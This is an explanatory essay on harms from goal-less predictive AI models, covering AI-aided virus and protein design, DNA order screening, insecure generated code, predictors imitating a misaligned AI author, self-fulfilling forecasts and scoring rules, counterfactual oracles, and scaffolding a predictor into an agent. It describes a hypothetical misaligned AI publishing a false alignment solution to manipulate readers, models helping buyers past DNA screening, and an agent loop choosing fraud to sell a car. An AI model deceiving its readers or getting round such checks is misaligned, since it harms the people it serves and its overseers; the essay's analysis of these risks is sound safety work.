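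Genome models can output long new sequences of DNA. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers recently used one to design a substantially modified virus from scratch, the first time anyone had used generative AI to design at the scale of a genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. This result shows that a model without goals can design a working virus, but it doesn't show that anyone could do the same for a human disease, which would be a different and probably harder problem.

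Protein models have also improved. The survey's earlier update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), describes AI-designed proteins that attach to targets in the human body far better than natural ones. This is useful for making medicines and could be useful for making toxins. It also cautions that many studies in this area lack peer review or independent replication. AI designs often fail when someone makes them, so the user has to produce and test several candidates. A model that proposes good candidates saves a skilled laboratory a lot of work but helps someone without a laboratory much less.

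A design model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports on a proposal to protect a narrow set of biological data, including data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, while leaving most biological data open. A model trained on the protected data could make it easier to design a dangerous virus. For a similar reason, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data.

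Many of these tools are easy to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological tools were rated as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both. In another study, only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards. The misuse ratings are judgements about a tool's abilities and accessibility, and don't show that anyone has caused harm with it.

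Using these models used to require expertise, but language models can now operate some of them for the user. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that connecting AI to automated laboratories may let a sophisticated group explore and improve dangerous designs faster. So far there is little research on how much the combination helps beginners. A beginner who can operate a design tool by typing requests may still be unable to tell a promising candidate from a useless one.

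### Screening orders for DNA

Someone with a design for a virus usually needs DNA to build it, and commercial suppliers make DNA to order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers synthetic DNA probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen, since the buyer doesn't need an infectious sample to start from. Some suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, and this screening doesn't depend on which model produced the design or whether the model had goals.

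Screening of DNA orders works best on sequences that resemble known threats, and new designs may not resemble them closely. Language models may also help people get past the checks. SecureBio tests this as one of a group of biological tasks for AI agents, and a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on the group. These computer-based tasks reveal a weakness that suppliers need to fix, but they don't show how often a real order would get through or what the buyer could do with the DNA.

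### Is information the main obstacle?

Sceptics about AI and biological weapons argue that lack of information was never the main obstacle, and that much of the information is already public. Their argument does not depend on a model's goals, and would apply equally to an assistant, a predictor or a library.

Experts disagree about what the obstacle is. Some cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* point to equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of carrying out complex procedures. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes through oral histories, disagrees about the materials. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says the technology also has peaceful uses and is commercially available. She argues that people overestimate how easy these weapons are to make because they treat access as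 the barrier and pay too little attention to tacit knowledge.

If the obstacle to causing mass harm is materials, a model's answers can't remove it, and controls on suppliers will do more good than controls on models. If the obstacle is skill, a model that is good at troubleshooting addresses it directly, and might give a small group some, though not all, of the help that once required an experienced colleague.

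A University of Cambridge article says that AI design models could well help someone design a weapon, but the weapon would also need repeated physical testing, and projects tend to get stuck between the computer and the laboratory. Evidence from legitimate science offers some support for this. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Amateurs working in secret would probably have more trouble there than professionals with good equipment.

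By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users through developing a biological weapon. They support this with examples, which can show that a model gives relevant guidance but not how many people would succeed by following it. The laboratory trial counts against the stronger versions of their claim, at least for novices in 2025. It only partly supports the sceptics, because much of the failure in the DNA task came from mistakes in the models' advice.

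Much of the information is public, but this is also less reassuring than it sounds. The internet group in the digital study could use the same public information and still scored about 5 per cent on the virology test. Finding the relevant information, recognising its relevance and applying it to a particular problem all take skill, and models are good at all three. The argument from public availability is stronger for simple facts than for troubleshooting, and it doesn't apply to new designs.

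The average result for novices may also be a poor measure of the danger. Only one group has to succeed for a mass attack to happen, and that group is likely to be unusually determined and to have some training. A model that didn't help most people could still be dangerous if it supplied the one skill such a group lacked.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent before the trial's results came out, and 0.2 per cent among those who answered again after seeing them. The forecasters also considered an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 5 per cent of the internet group. Their median estimate was then 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold improvement in the laboratory only roughly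 doubled the estimated risk. They evidently believed that the model's help would matter but that several other obstacles would remain.

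## How can a faithful prediction be a dangerous output?

The outbreaks and weapons discussed so far mostly involve someone who wants to do harm. A predictor can also harm a well-meaning user, even when it predicts accurately, because the most probable text can differ from the text the user needs. It may reproduce common mistakes or predict the writing of a dangerous author. It may also answer a request as worded and leave out a safeguard the user didn't think to mention. Predictions that change their own outcome raise a separate problem.

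### Reproducing human error

Much published code contains bugs, so an accurate model of published code has to predict bugs too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested how this affected Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex was close to a pure predictor because OpenAI had trained it to predict 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work.

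The researchers used 158 short programming problems, each with a written description and tests for checking solutions. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They then prompted Codex with three solved problems, followed by a new one to solve. The three solutions were all correct in some prompts and all buggy in others.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after clean ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks where larger models do worse, points out that larger versions of Codex still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones, even after buggy examples.

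A simple calculation suggests why a better predictor might be more sensitive to bugs. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and leave a bug in 5 per cent of their functions, while the other half are careless and leave one in 40 per cent. Without information about a particular programmer, a model should assign a 22.5 per cent probability to a bug in the next function. Three buggy functions are 8³, or 512, times as likely to come from a careless programmer as from a careful one, so a model that detects those bugs should raise the probability to almost 40 per cent. After three correct functions, it should lower the probability to about 12 per cent. A weaker model that can't distinguish subtle bugs from correct code would give 22.5 per cent in both cases.

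The buggy examples might instead have confused Codex because they were unlike its training data. Chen and colleagues think this was probably not a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of code with the same sorts of bugs. They suggest removing bad code from the training data, or labelling code by quality during training and then putting the "high quality" label in the prompt. The second method would use conditioning to get the better code the model can already write.

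The coding models of 2025 and 2026 are no longer pure predictors, because their developers also train them to complete tasks. But they still produce security flaws, which are easy to miss because a program can do everything the user asked and still let an attacker in. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families across three successive generations. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, and the researchers checked whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack.

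In every family, the newest generation wrote more working, secure code than the first. But every family's newest generation still wrote some working code that was insecure, and the newest proprietary models made some memory and arithmetic errors that earlier versions had avoided.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports an average security pass rate of 56 per cent across more than 100 models tested over four years, and no change in that rate. Veracode sells code-security products, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. An average over many models can also stay flat while each family improves. The comparison of successive generations is better evidence about whether newer models are safer.

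Larger tasks have produced worse results. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested AI agents on SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects, and found exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70 per cent of their working solutions. Kadam (2026) reports in *Beyond Passing Tests* that the leading agents now write working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. This may be less of an improvement than it seems, because the first figure is a share of working solutions and the second is a share of all tasks. If the newer agents produced working code on 60 per cent of the tasks, for example, two-thirds of their working solutions would be insecure.

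These studies show that the flaws persist, but they don't show how much of the problem comes from imitation. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) states as background that models learn both secure and insecure habits from open-source code. Later training may add to the problem if it rewards working code without checking whether it is secure. An older study by Asare and colleagues, described by Kadam, gives more direct evidence of imitation. They recreated situations in which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities, and GitHub's Copilot, an assistant built on Codex's descendants, reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the fix.

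### Predicting a dangerous author

To continue a text well, a predictor has to infer what kind of author probably wrote it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a request for very advanced work could lead a predictor to imitate a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its developers.

The paper illustrates this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A predictor asked to continue such a game would therefore do best to predict a computer's moves, which is harmless in chess.

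Suppose a user asks the predictor for a text, published one year from now, that completely solves the problem of making advanced AI safe. Human researchers are unlikely to find a solution so soon, but a misaligned AI might publish a false one to manipulate its readers. If the predictor assigns a higher probability to the misaligned AI having written the text, it will output its best guess at what that AI would write, even though the predictor doesn't have the goal of manipulating anyone.

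The danger is greater when humans are less likely to produce the requested work. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to such an AI existing, and treats it as certain that the AI would publish the text if it existed. If the text appears, the chance that it came from the AI is about 1 per cent when humans had a 1 in 10 chance of producing it, and about 91 per cent when they had a 1 in 10,000 chance.

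This can happen if the predictor treats a misaligned AI as possible, even if the training data contain no writing by one. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent either. The paper compares it to a human researcher doing his best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and says it would be very unwise to trust him. That seems right, but a predictor with roughly human ability would produce roughly human-level deception, which careful reviewers would have some chance of catching.

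Most of the proposed remedies are meant to make a human author more probable. A user could describe a world in which AI progress has stopped, perhaps because a disaster destroyed the computer chip factories. The paper also considers a nuclear war after which some surviving AI safety researchers continue their work for many years without anyone building a dangerous AI.

A prompt can only supply evidence about the world, and a powerful AI that already existed could have faked that evidence. So no description of the future can bring the probability of a malign author below the probability the predictor assigns to such an AI existing today. Training only on older data would lower that starting probability, but it would also leave the model with less training data and less information about recent work.

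Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict an AI author. They would have to catch practically all of it, and a superintelligent AI could still get its message into the data by persuading people to write it. Alternatively, a user could describe a world in which developers build AI by a safe method, so that an AI author would be harmless, but the user would need a good idea of what a safe method is.

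Another proposal is to split a large research problem into many small ones, each easy enough that a human could plausibly have solved it. But each request could sample a malign author. If the chance is 1 per cent each time and the requests are independent, 100 requests give a 63 per cent chance of sampling one at least once. The user also cannot safely feed the results of one run into the next, because a year of research that seems to appear overnight is a sign that an AI wrote it.

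The paper also considers accepting only outputs that a computer can check, such as formal proofs, so that it matters less who the predicted author is. This would rule out nearly everything people want from a powerful AI, because they don't know how to verify it formally.

The final proposal is to ask for less. A user would make requests more ambitious only while the results kept improving, and would never ask for more than some conceivable group of humans could achieve. This seems the most practical remedy, since asking for work beyond the model's ability adds risk but little benefit. But it limits what people can safely get from a predictor, and the paper accepts that careful conditioning will stop working at some level of capability.

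So far the argument is mostly theoretical. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI with a statement that an AI writer had written it, which is some evidence that models treat AIs as possible authors of the text they predict. GPT-3.5 had received further training after it was trained to predict text, so the result may not apply to a base model. The result also doesn't show that a model would predict a malign author.

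When researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution. Today, the most likely author of such a document is probably an overconfident human. A user who wanted a real solution would have to rule out cranks, jokes and fiction, perhaps by adding expert endorsements to the prompt. But ruling out these ordinary explanations may make it more likely that the author is an AI.

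The remedies also depend on conditions the user doesn't control. The paper acknowledges that predicting the future is fairly safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist by then, and very unsafe if they are likely to. Without a good remedy, the method would work mainly in worlds that would have been safe anyway.

### Leaving out what nobody mentioned

Suppose a shop owner asks for a script to free up space on her computer by deleting old files. The script works, but the files it deletes include tax records she is legally required to keep. Many programmers would have written the same script, since she never mentioned the records.

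The recipe request in the *FAQ*, where the user receives a script that starts a powerful agent, is an extreme version of this. The new agent need not share the predictor's lack of goals. porby nevertheless regards the case as no different from any other failure to specify what the user wanted. (How much work it would take to turn a predictor into such an agent is a separate matter.)

porby's reply, that a capable predictor can infer what the user wants, rests on how predictors are trained. Training rewards a model for extracting as much information as it can from a prompt, and people's words are easier to predict if the model can work out what they mean. He thinks GPT-4 could already do this well enough to handle the recipe request. But he acknowledges that one could object that producing text that shows understanding is not the same as using that understanding in practice. He also says that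 good behaviour is not guaranteed, since it depends on how people condition the model, and they have got this wrong before.

The coding studies offer a partial test of his reply. The tasks used by Santos de Moura and colleagues involve operations that affect security, but their descriptions never mention security. A competent programmer would understand that the user wants the code to be secure anyway. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) uses a similar approach in 450 tasks, which range from writing a single function to working on a whole software project. Newer generations of models did better in the first study, which supports porby's expectation that stronger models will cope better with unstated requirements, although some of the improvement may come from later training rather than better prediction.

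But understanding what the user wants isn't enough, because models don't always provide a safeguard even when a user mentions the danger. According to Kadam, most working solutions on SusVibes were insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. He also cites a study by Khoury and colleagues in which ChatGPT could identify potential vulnerabilities but often still wrote code that attackers could exploit.

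Adding a safeguard can also break the program. In tests of four open-weight models, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that 29.2 per cent of working programs failed a security test. Giving the models relevant security information made their code more secure on average, but less of it worked. In one task, several programs blocked the characters an attacker could use in a language setting, but also rejected legitimate requests that listed more than one language.

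The commenter on the *FAQ* who worried about runaway self-replicating machines was imagining a much larger mismatch between abilities. A system might be far better than any human at inventing new technology but only slightly better at foreseeing the consequences, and so cause a disaster by accident.

porby's remedy, conditioning the predictor to simulate an agent that checks with people first, would help if the simulated agent recognised that an action was drastic. But its foresight depends on the predictor's abilities, and those are exactly what the commenter supposes to be weak. A prompt that asks for caution could produce a reassuring safety review that misses the same danger.

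The gap between working code and secure code is a small, measurable example of this mismatch. The models are better at making a program do something than at preventing it from doing harm. It is much less clear whether a similar gap would remain in a system that could invent dangerous new technology, since the same training might also improve its foresight.

One possible safeguard is to have a person read every plan before anyone carries it out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a case for this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of an early AI safety organisation. He distinguished an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out, from a tool, which works out the best action and displays it. Google Maps, for example, shows a route but doesn't drive the car, so the driver can ignore a route he dislikes.

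Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* that displaying a plan doesn't make it safe. Google Maps is an easy case because drivers know what they want from a route and can usually recognise a bad one. A plan to cure a disease could have far too many consequences for anyone to read through. The tool would have to select which ones to show, and it would need information about what people care about to select them well.

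Unlike a program that searches for the best plan, a predictor writes what some author would probably write. This should help with familiar plans, because a good author usually mentions the familiar dangers and an accurate prediction would include those warnings. It helps less with a new invention, whose dangers nobody has yet written about.

Karnofsky's safeguard would still stop plans with faults the reader can see, such as a recipe that asks the cook to run a computer program. But people may become less careful when a model has done the work. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, which Kadam describes, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. They could read the code before using it but still didn't notice the flaws.

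## What happens when a prediction changes the thing it predicts?

A bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, so the bank charges her a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Traffic forecasts do this because drivers change their routes, and stock price forecasts do it because traders act on them. An accurate forecast can therefore help cause the harm it describes, even if the model has no preference about the outcome.

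### Stable points

In ordinary training, a developer compares models on the same fixed data. When predictions are performative, people respond to them, so each model produces its own data. Perdomo and colleagues define a model's performative risk as its average loss on the data produced when people act on its predictions. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A model is a stable point if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that its use produces, so a developer who retrains it on those data gets the same model back.

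Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable forecast, one that is exactly right once announced, need not have the lowest expected error. In one version of their example, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time if the forecast is 50 per cent, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a tenth of a point to the true chance. The stable forecast is about 72.2 per cent. But a forecast of 75 per cent has a slightly lower expected squared error (0.2000 against 0.2006), although the true chance is then only 72.5 per cent. Overstating the chance of heads makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

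### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast, p, of the chance that a bank will suffer a run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. If p is below 0.5, depositors stay fairly calm, and the true chance of a run is 0.3. If p is 0.5 or more, they panic, and the true chance is 0.95.

Both 0.3 and 0.95 are then self-consistent forecasts. Which one retraining reaches depends on the model's starting forecast, not on which is better. If the model starts at 0.4, runs occur at 30 per cent of banks and retraining moves the forecast to 0.3. If it starts at 0.6, runs occur at 95 per cent and the forecast moves to 0.95.

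The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for the calm forecast and 0.0475 for the alarming one. If a company tried each model on a hundred such banks and kept the one with the smaller error, it would keep the model that forecasts 0.95, even though about 95 of that model's banks had suffered runs, compared with about 30 of the other's. Neither model has the goal of causing a run, and the alarming forecast has a smaller error only because the outcome is more certain when depositors panic than when they stay calm.

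The lower, calmer forecast would have been the more accurate one if it had cut the true chance to 0.02, since its error would then have been about 0.02. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives its own bank-run example, in which forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. But under the paper's formula, a forecaster who announced that a run was certain would do better than either, with an error of 0.054, because the true chance of a run would rise to 94.6 per cent.

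### When selection begins to resemble a goal

A model might output 0.95 only because its training records come from a year of panics. That forecast would do harm, but the training didn't favour it for its effects, and records from a calm year would have produced a lower one.

The company that compares errors after publication has two candidates that both accurately describe what follows from their own publication, so it can only distinguish them by the effects of their forecasts. If depositors changed so that reassurance had the more certain effect, the company would start choosing the reassuring model. The selection process therefore behaves as if its goal were to make the world more predictable. Because it selects for some outcomes over others, the process counts as goal-directed even if neither model does, and many rounds of such selection could produce a model that steers events across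 a wide range of questions.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that economic competition could select for influential predictions even if nobody intends it, as could a model that searches among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise badly once its predictions can affect what happens. By contrast, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, develop methods for minimising performative risk directly, because stable points can be far from the optimum. That may be sensible for a lender with a narrow model, but it would reward a powerful general predictor for steering the world.

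Ordinary language model training gives much less reason for concern. The *FAQ* considers whether a model might learn to make predictions that make its later predictions easier. porby argues that the model could do this only by distorting an earlier prediction, which would raise its loss on that word, and training would offer no later benefit to offset the loss. Rewarding the model for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode would allow the behaviour, because a worse prediction early on could lead to more correct ones later.

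Question 28 of the *FAQ* covers self-referring predictions, where the model's prediction influences the thing it is predicting. porby accepts that the model could in principle output anything if neither its training nor its prompt narrowed the answer. He thinks this is very unlikely in practice, because even a short prompt contains a lot of information about what should come next. Different prompts also lead to different self-referring predictions, so a model would need a strong and consistent bias to keep choosing malign ones. In a small demonstration he calls weak, ChatGPT answered a self-referring prompt with "mirror" in three of eight runs and "consistency" in two. After a subtle change to the prompt, it guessed correctly every time.

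This is a good argument against expecting a plain predictor to look for harmful stable points. It is less reassuring about any particular forecast, because the context may lead the predictor to the harmful answer. For example, a prompt that describes an alarmist newspaper could be enough to produce a forecast of 0.95.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals already use small statistical models that nobody suspects of having goals. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) gives a theoretical proof that such a model can harm patients and still appear accurate after a hospital adopts it.

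The main example is a medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But they are the patients it helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

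An invented example shows why the usual check misses this. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 per cent of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without it. When the centre stops treating the patients with fast-growing tumours, overall survival falls from 50 to 40 per cent. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

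The proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one new yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats the group with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment benefits every group, the AUC cannot fall. Yet the policy is harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone, and beneficial if it used to treat no one, so we can't tell from a higher AUC whether the model helped. The AUC can also fall because the model helped, for example when it identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and treatment then prevents many of the attacks.

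In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40 per cent survival for the fast-growing group but only 20 per cent survived, so a calibration check would reveal that something had changed. But a useful model also loses its calibration, because it changes what happens to patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after adoption has made no difference to outcomes.

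Retraining on the new records would make matters worse. The model would then correctly predict 20 per cent, and the centre would go on withholding treatment. This situation would be harmful and stable, even though nobody had selected for it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients because a model predicts that less than 10 per cent would survive, the hospital may never notice that better machines have improved their chances.

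Van Amsterdam and colleagues support their proof with simulations but no patient data, so they don't show how often this happens. In some simulated cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse, even though the treatment effects weren't unusually large. They recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get the model, then comparing patient outcomes between the two groups.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

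In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is a superintelligent agent willing to manipulate its readers for reward, and proposes a way to score it that makes manipulation pointless.

In their counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Since it can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read it.

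In the bank example, the design removes the oracle's incentive to cause a run, but its answer can still cause one. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.3 when the newspaper prints nothing, and depositors panic at any forecast above 0.25. The oracle answers 0.3 and gains nothing from a panic, but when the newspaper prints that forecast, the chance of a run rises to 0.95.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap between read and unread answers in a toy experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which earned more when investors saw a favourable forecast. A company that would have made a profit of 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

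This gap can be useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to prove false because someone acted on them. They need to know what will happen if nobody acts.

The method also limits what people can ask. An automatic system must be able to score the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. Users must also do without the hidden answers, because if they asked a second oracle the same question, the first might predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

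### Changing the score

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a different scoring rule could make honest forecasts the best strategy even when people read them. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it is public. They prove that every standard rule that rewards honesty about events the forecaster can't influence has performative cases where the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. A small exaggeration reduces accuracy very little, but it can make the outcome more predictable, as in the coin example.

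For questions with two possible outcomes, they show how to design scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts influence events. These rules must penalise inaccuracy heavily relative to the extra reward they give for predictable outcomes. They also prove that, for questions with more than two outcomes, their error bounds cannot be made arbitrarily small. Honesty also doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast to publish, since 0.1 and 0.9 are equally honest in their bank example.

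Another approach is to ask the predictor what would happen under each action a person might take. This removes the forecast's effect on the outcome of a given action, but the predictor can still influence which action the person chooses. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a hospital must choose between a treatment that works half the time and one that works a quarter of the time. If the predictor gives accurate forecasts, the hospital chooses the better treatment, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it falsely puts the better treatment's success rate at 20 per cent, the hospital chooses the worse one, and the expected score improves to −0.56 because the result is easier to predict.

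Hudson proposes using two predictors and subtracting each one's score from the other's. A more predictable treatment then raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the hospital towards it. Hudson proves that if the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment, it will choose the better treatment and get honest forecasts about it.

The proof assumes that both predictors have access to the true probabilities. The user also has to describe the options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, if a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, the predictor can still influence what he orders there. The experiments used an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and training that deliberately rewarded influence. Models without the new scoring became more accurate about the actions people chose but less accurate overall, and the benefit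 to users stopped growing. With the new scoring, both overall accuracy and the benefit to users kept rising.

### Keeping deployment outcomes out of training

The most direct remedy is to stop training from rewarding a model for what its predictions cause. Bengio and colleagues require this of their proposed predictor. Developers would train each version on a fixed dataset and could not choose between saved versions by comparing their errors after release. The company in the bank example would break this rule by comparing its two models on banks that had already responded to the predictions.

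The predictor could still forecast its own effects. It would estimate the chance of a run after each forecast the newspaper might print. Separate software would then choose among the self-consistent forecasts using criteria that people could inspect, and could pick 0.3 because that forecast would lead to fewer runs. Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent, for instance if an alarming one prompts a rescue and a reassuring one prevents the rescue. The software could then choose the forecast closest to the chance of a run that would result from printing it.

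This makes the choice between outcomes explicit instead of leaving it to training, but someone still has to make it. A newspaper that profits from panics could set the criteria to favour 0.95.

Outcomes can also influence a predictor through later training, since Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add them to a future version's training data as ordinary observations. A record that the bank failed after an alarming forecast would be true, and a predictor that understood the cause could learn from it safely. A simpler model might make the same kind of mistake as the retrained radiotherapy model and learn only that such banks fail. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, but this leaves less data to learn from, and the loss grows as more decisions rely on AI.

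If customers kept buying from whichever company's forecasts came true most often, they would also be selecting for self-fulfilling forecasts, even if every company followed the training rule.

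## How much work turns a predictor into an agent?

Keeping outcomes out of training protects a predictor from acquiring a goal, but someone can still add one afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the simplest way. A user asks the model what one should do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, tells the model what happened, and asks again.

### The conversion loop

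Suppose a man wants to sell his car for at least £5,000 and writes a short program that uses a predictor to do it. The program keeps a text file whose first line states his goal.

1. The program sends the file to the predictor and asks what a skilled seller with this goal would do next. The goal is in the file, and to the predictor it is text like any other.
2. The predictor answers with the wording of an advert. The advert serves the goal, but the predictor would have written the next step just as readily for a man who wanted to scrap the car.
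3. The program posts the advert. It would carry out any instruction that arrived in the right format.
4. A buyer offers £4,200. The program adds the offer to the file, which now serves as the system's memory, and returns to the first step.

The predictor's weights do not change over a hundred rounds, yet the whole system keeps working towards £5,000. If the website takes the advert down, the predictor's next answer will probably be to post it somewhere else.

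In the comments below the *FAQ*, porby makes the same point with a thermostat. A thermostat by itself has no preferred temperature, but a thermostat set to 72 degrees does. Whether a system counts as goal agnostic therefore depends on what one includes in the system.

The program could instead list several actions and ask the predictor how likely each one is to end in a sale at £5,000, rather than asking what a skilled seller would do. Suppose the predictor gives 30 per cent for waiting, 45 per cent for cleaning the car and taking new photographs, and 70 per cent for hiding that it was once in a crash. A program that always picks the action with the highest probability will commit fraud, even though nobody asked it to and every prediction was accurate.

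In this version, the rule for comparing actions contains part of the goal. This version is also more dangerous, because it selects only for success and drops the habits and scruples that come with imitating a person. A design that outputs only probabilities, like the Scientist AI, is well suited to this use.

A programmer could write either loop in an afternoon, but the resulting agent might be unreliable, and fixing that is the hard part. If the predictor chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time at each step and any mistake ruins the task, the agent will complete a 20-step task only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it will succeed 82 per cent of the time.

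### What the methods cost

Scaffolding like the car seller's program needs no training, only some programming and many runs of the model. Fine-tuning on examples continues the original training, so the model still learns by predicting text, but from a small and much narrower selection, such as records of people completing tasks. Reinforcement learning usually takes more work, because the model has to attempt each task many times and the developer needs some way to score the attempts.

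Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such methods on a common scale. They reviewed published results on tool use, prompting, scaffolding, and methods for choosing among several answers or generating training data. For each method, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most methods matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

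So if a model cost $100 million to train, someone else might have spent less than $1 million to get an improvement that would otherwise have required about five times the computing power. That comparison is rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and each method helped on different tasks, so the gains can't simply be multiplied together. The estimates also date from 2023, before developers applied heavy reinforcement learning to agents, and the 1 per cent figure may be far too low for a leading agent of 2026.

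The estimates also don't show where the improvement comes from. A cheap method may be enough to bring out an ability the base model already has, but if only long and expensive training can create that ability, far fewer people will be able to turn a predictor into a capable agent.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For the mathematics tests, they started from true base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and put no sample solutions in the prompt.

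When each model had one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better on every test. But the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then did better. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its reinforcement-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the score at 256 attempts.

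For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. It scores 5 per cent with one attempt at each, but with 128 it will almost certainly solve both. If training makes it solve one problem every time and the other never, it will score 50 per cent however many attempts it gets.

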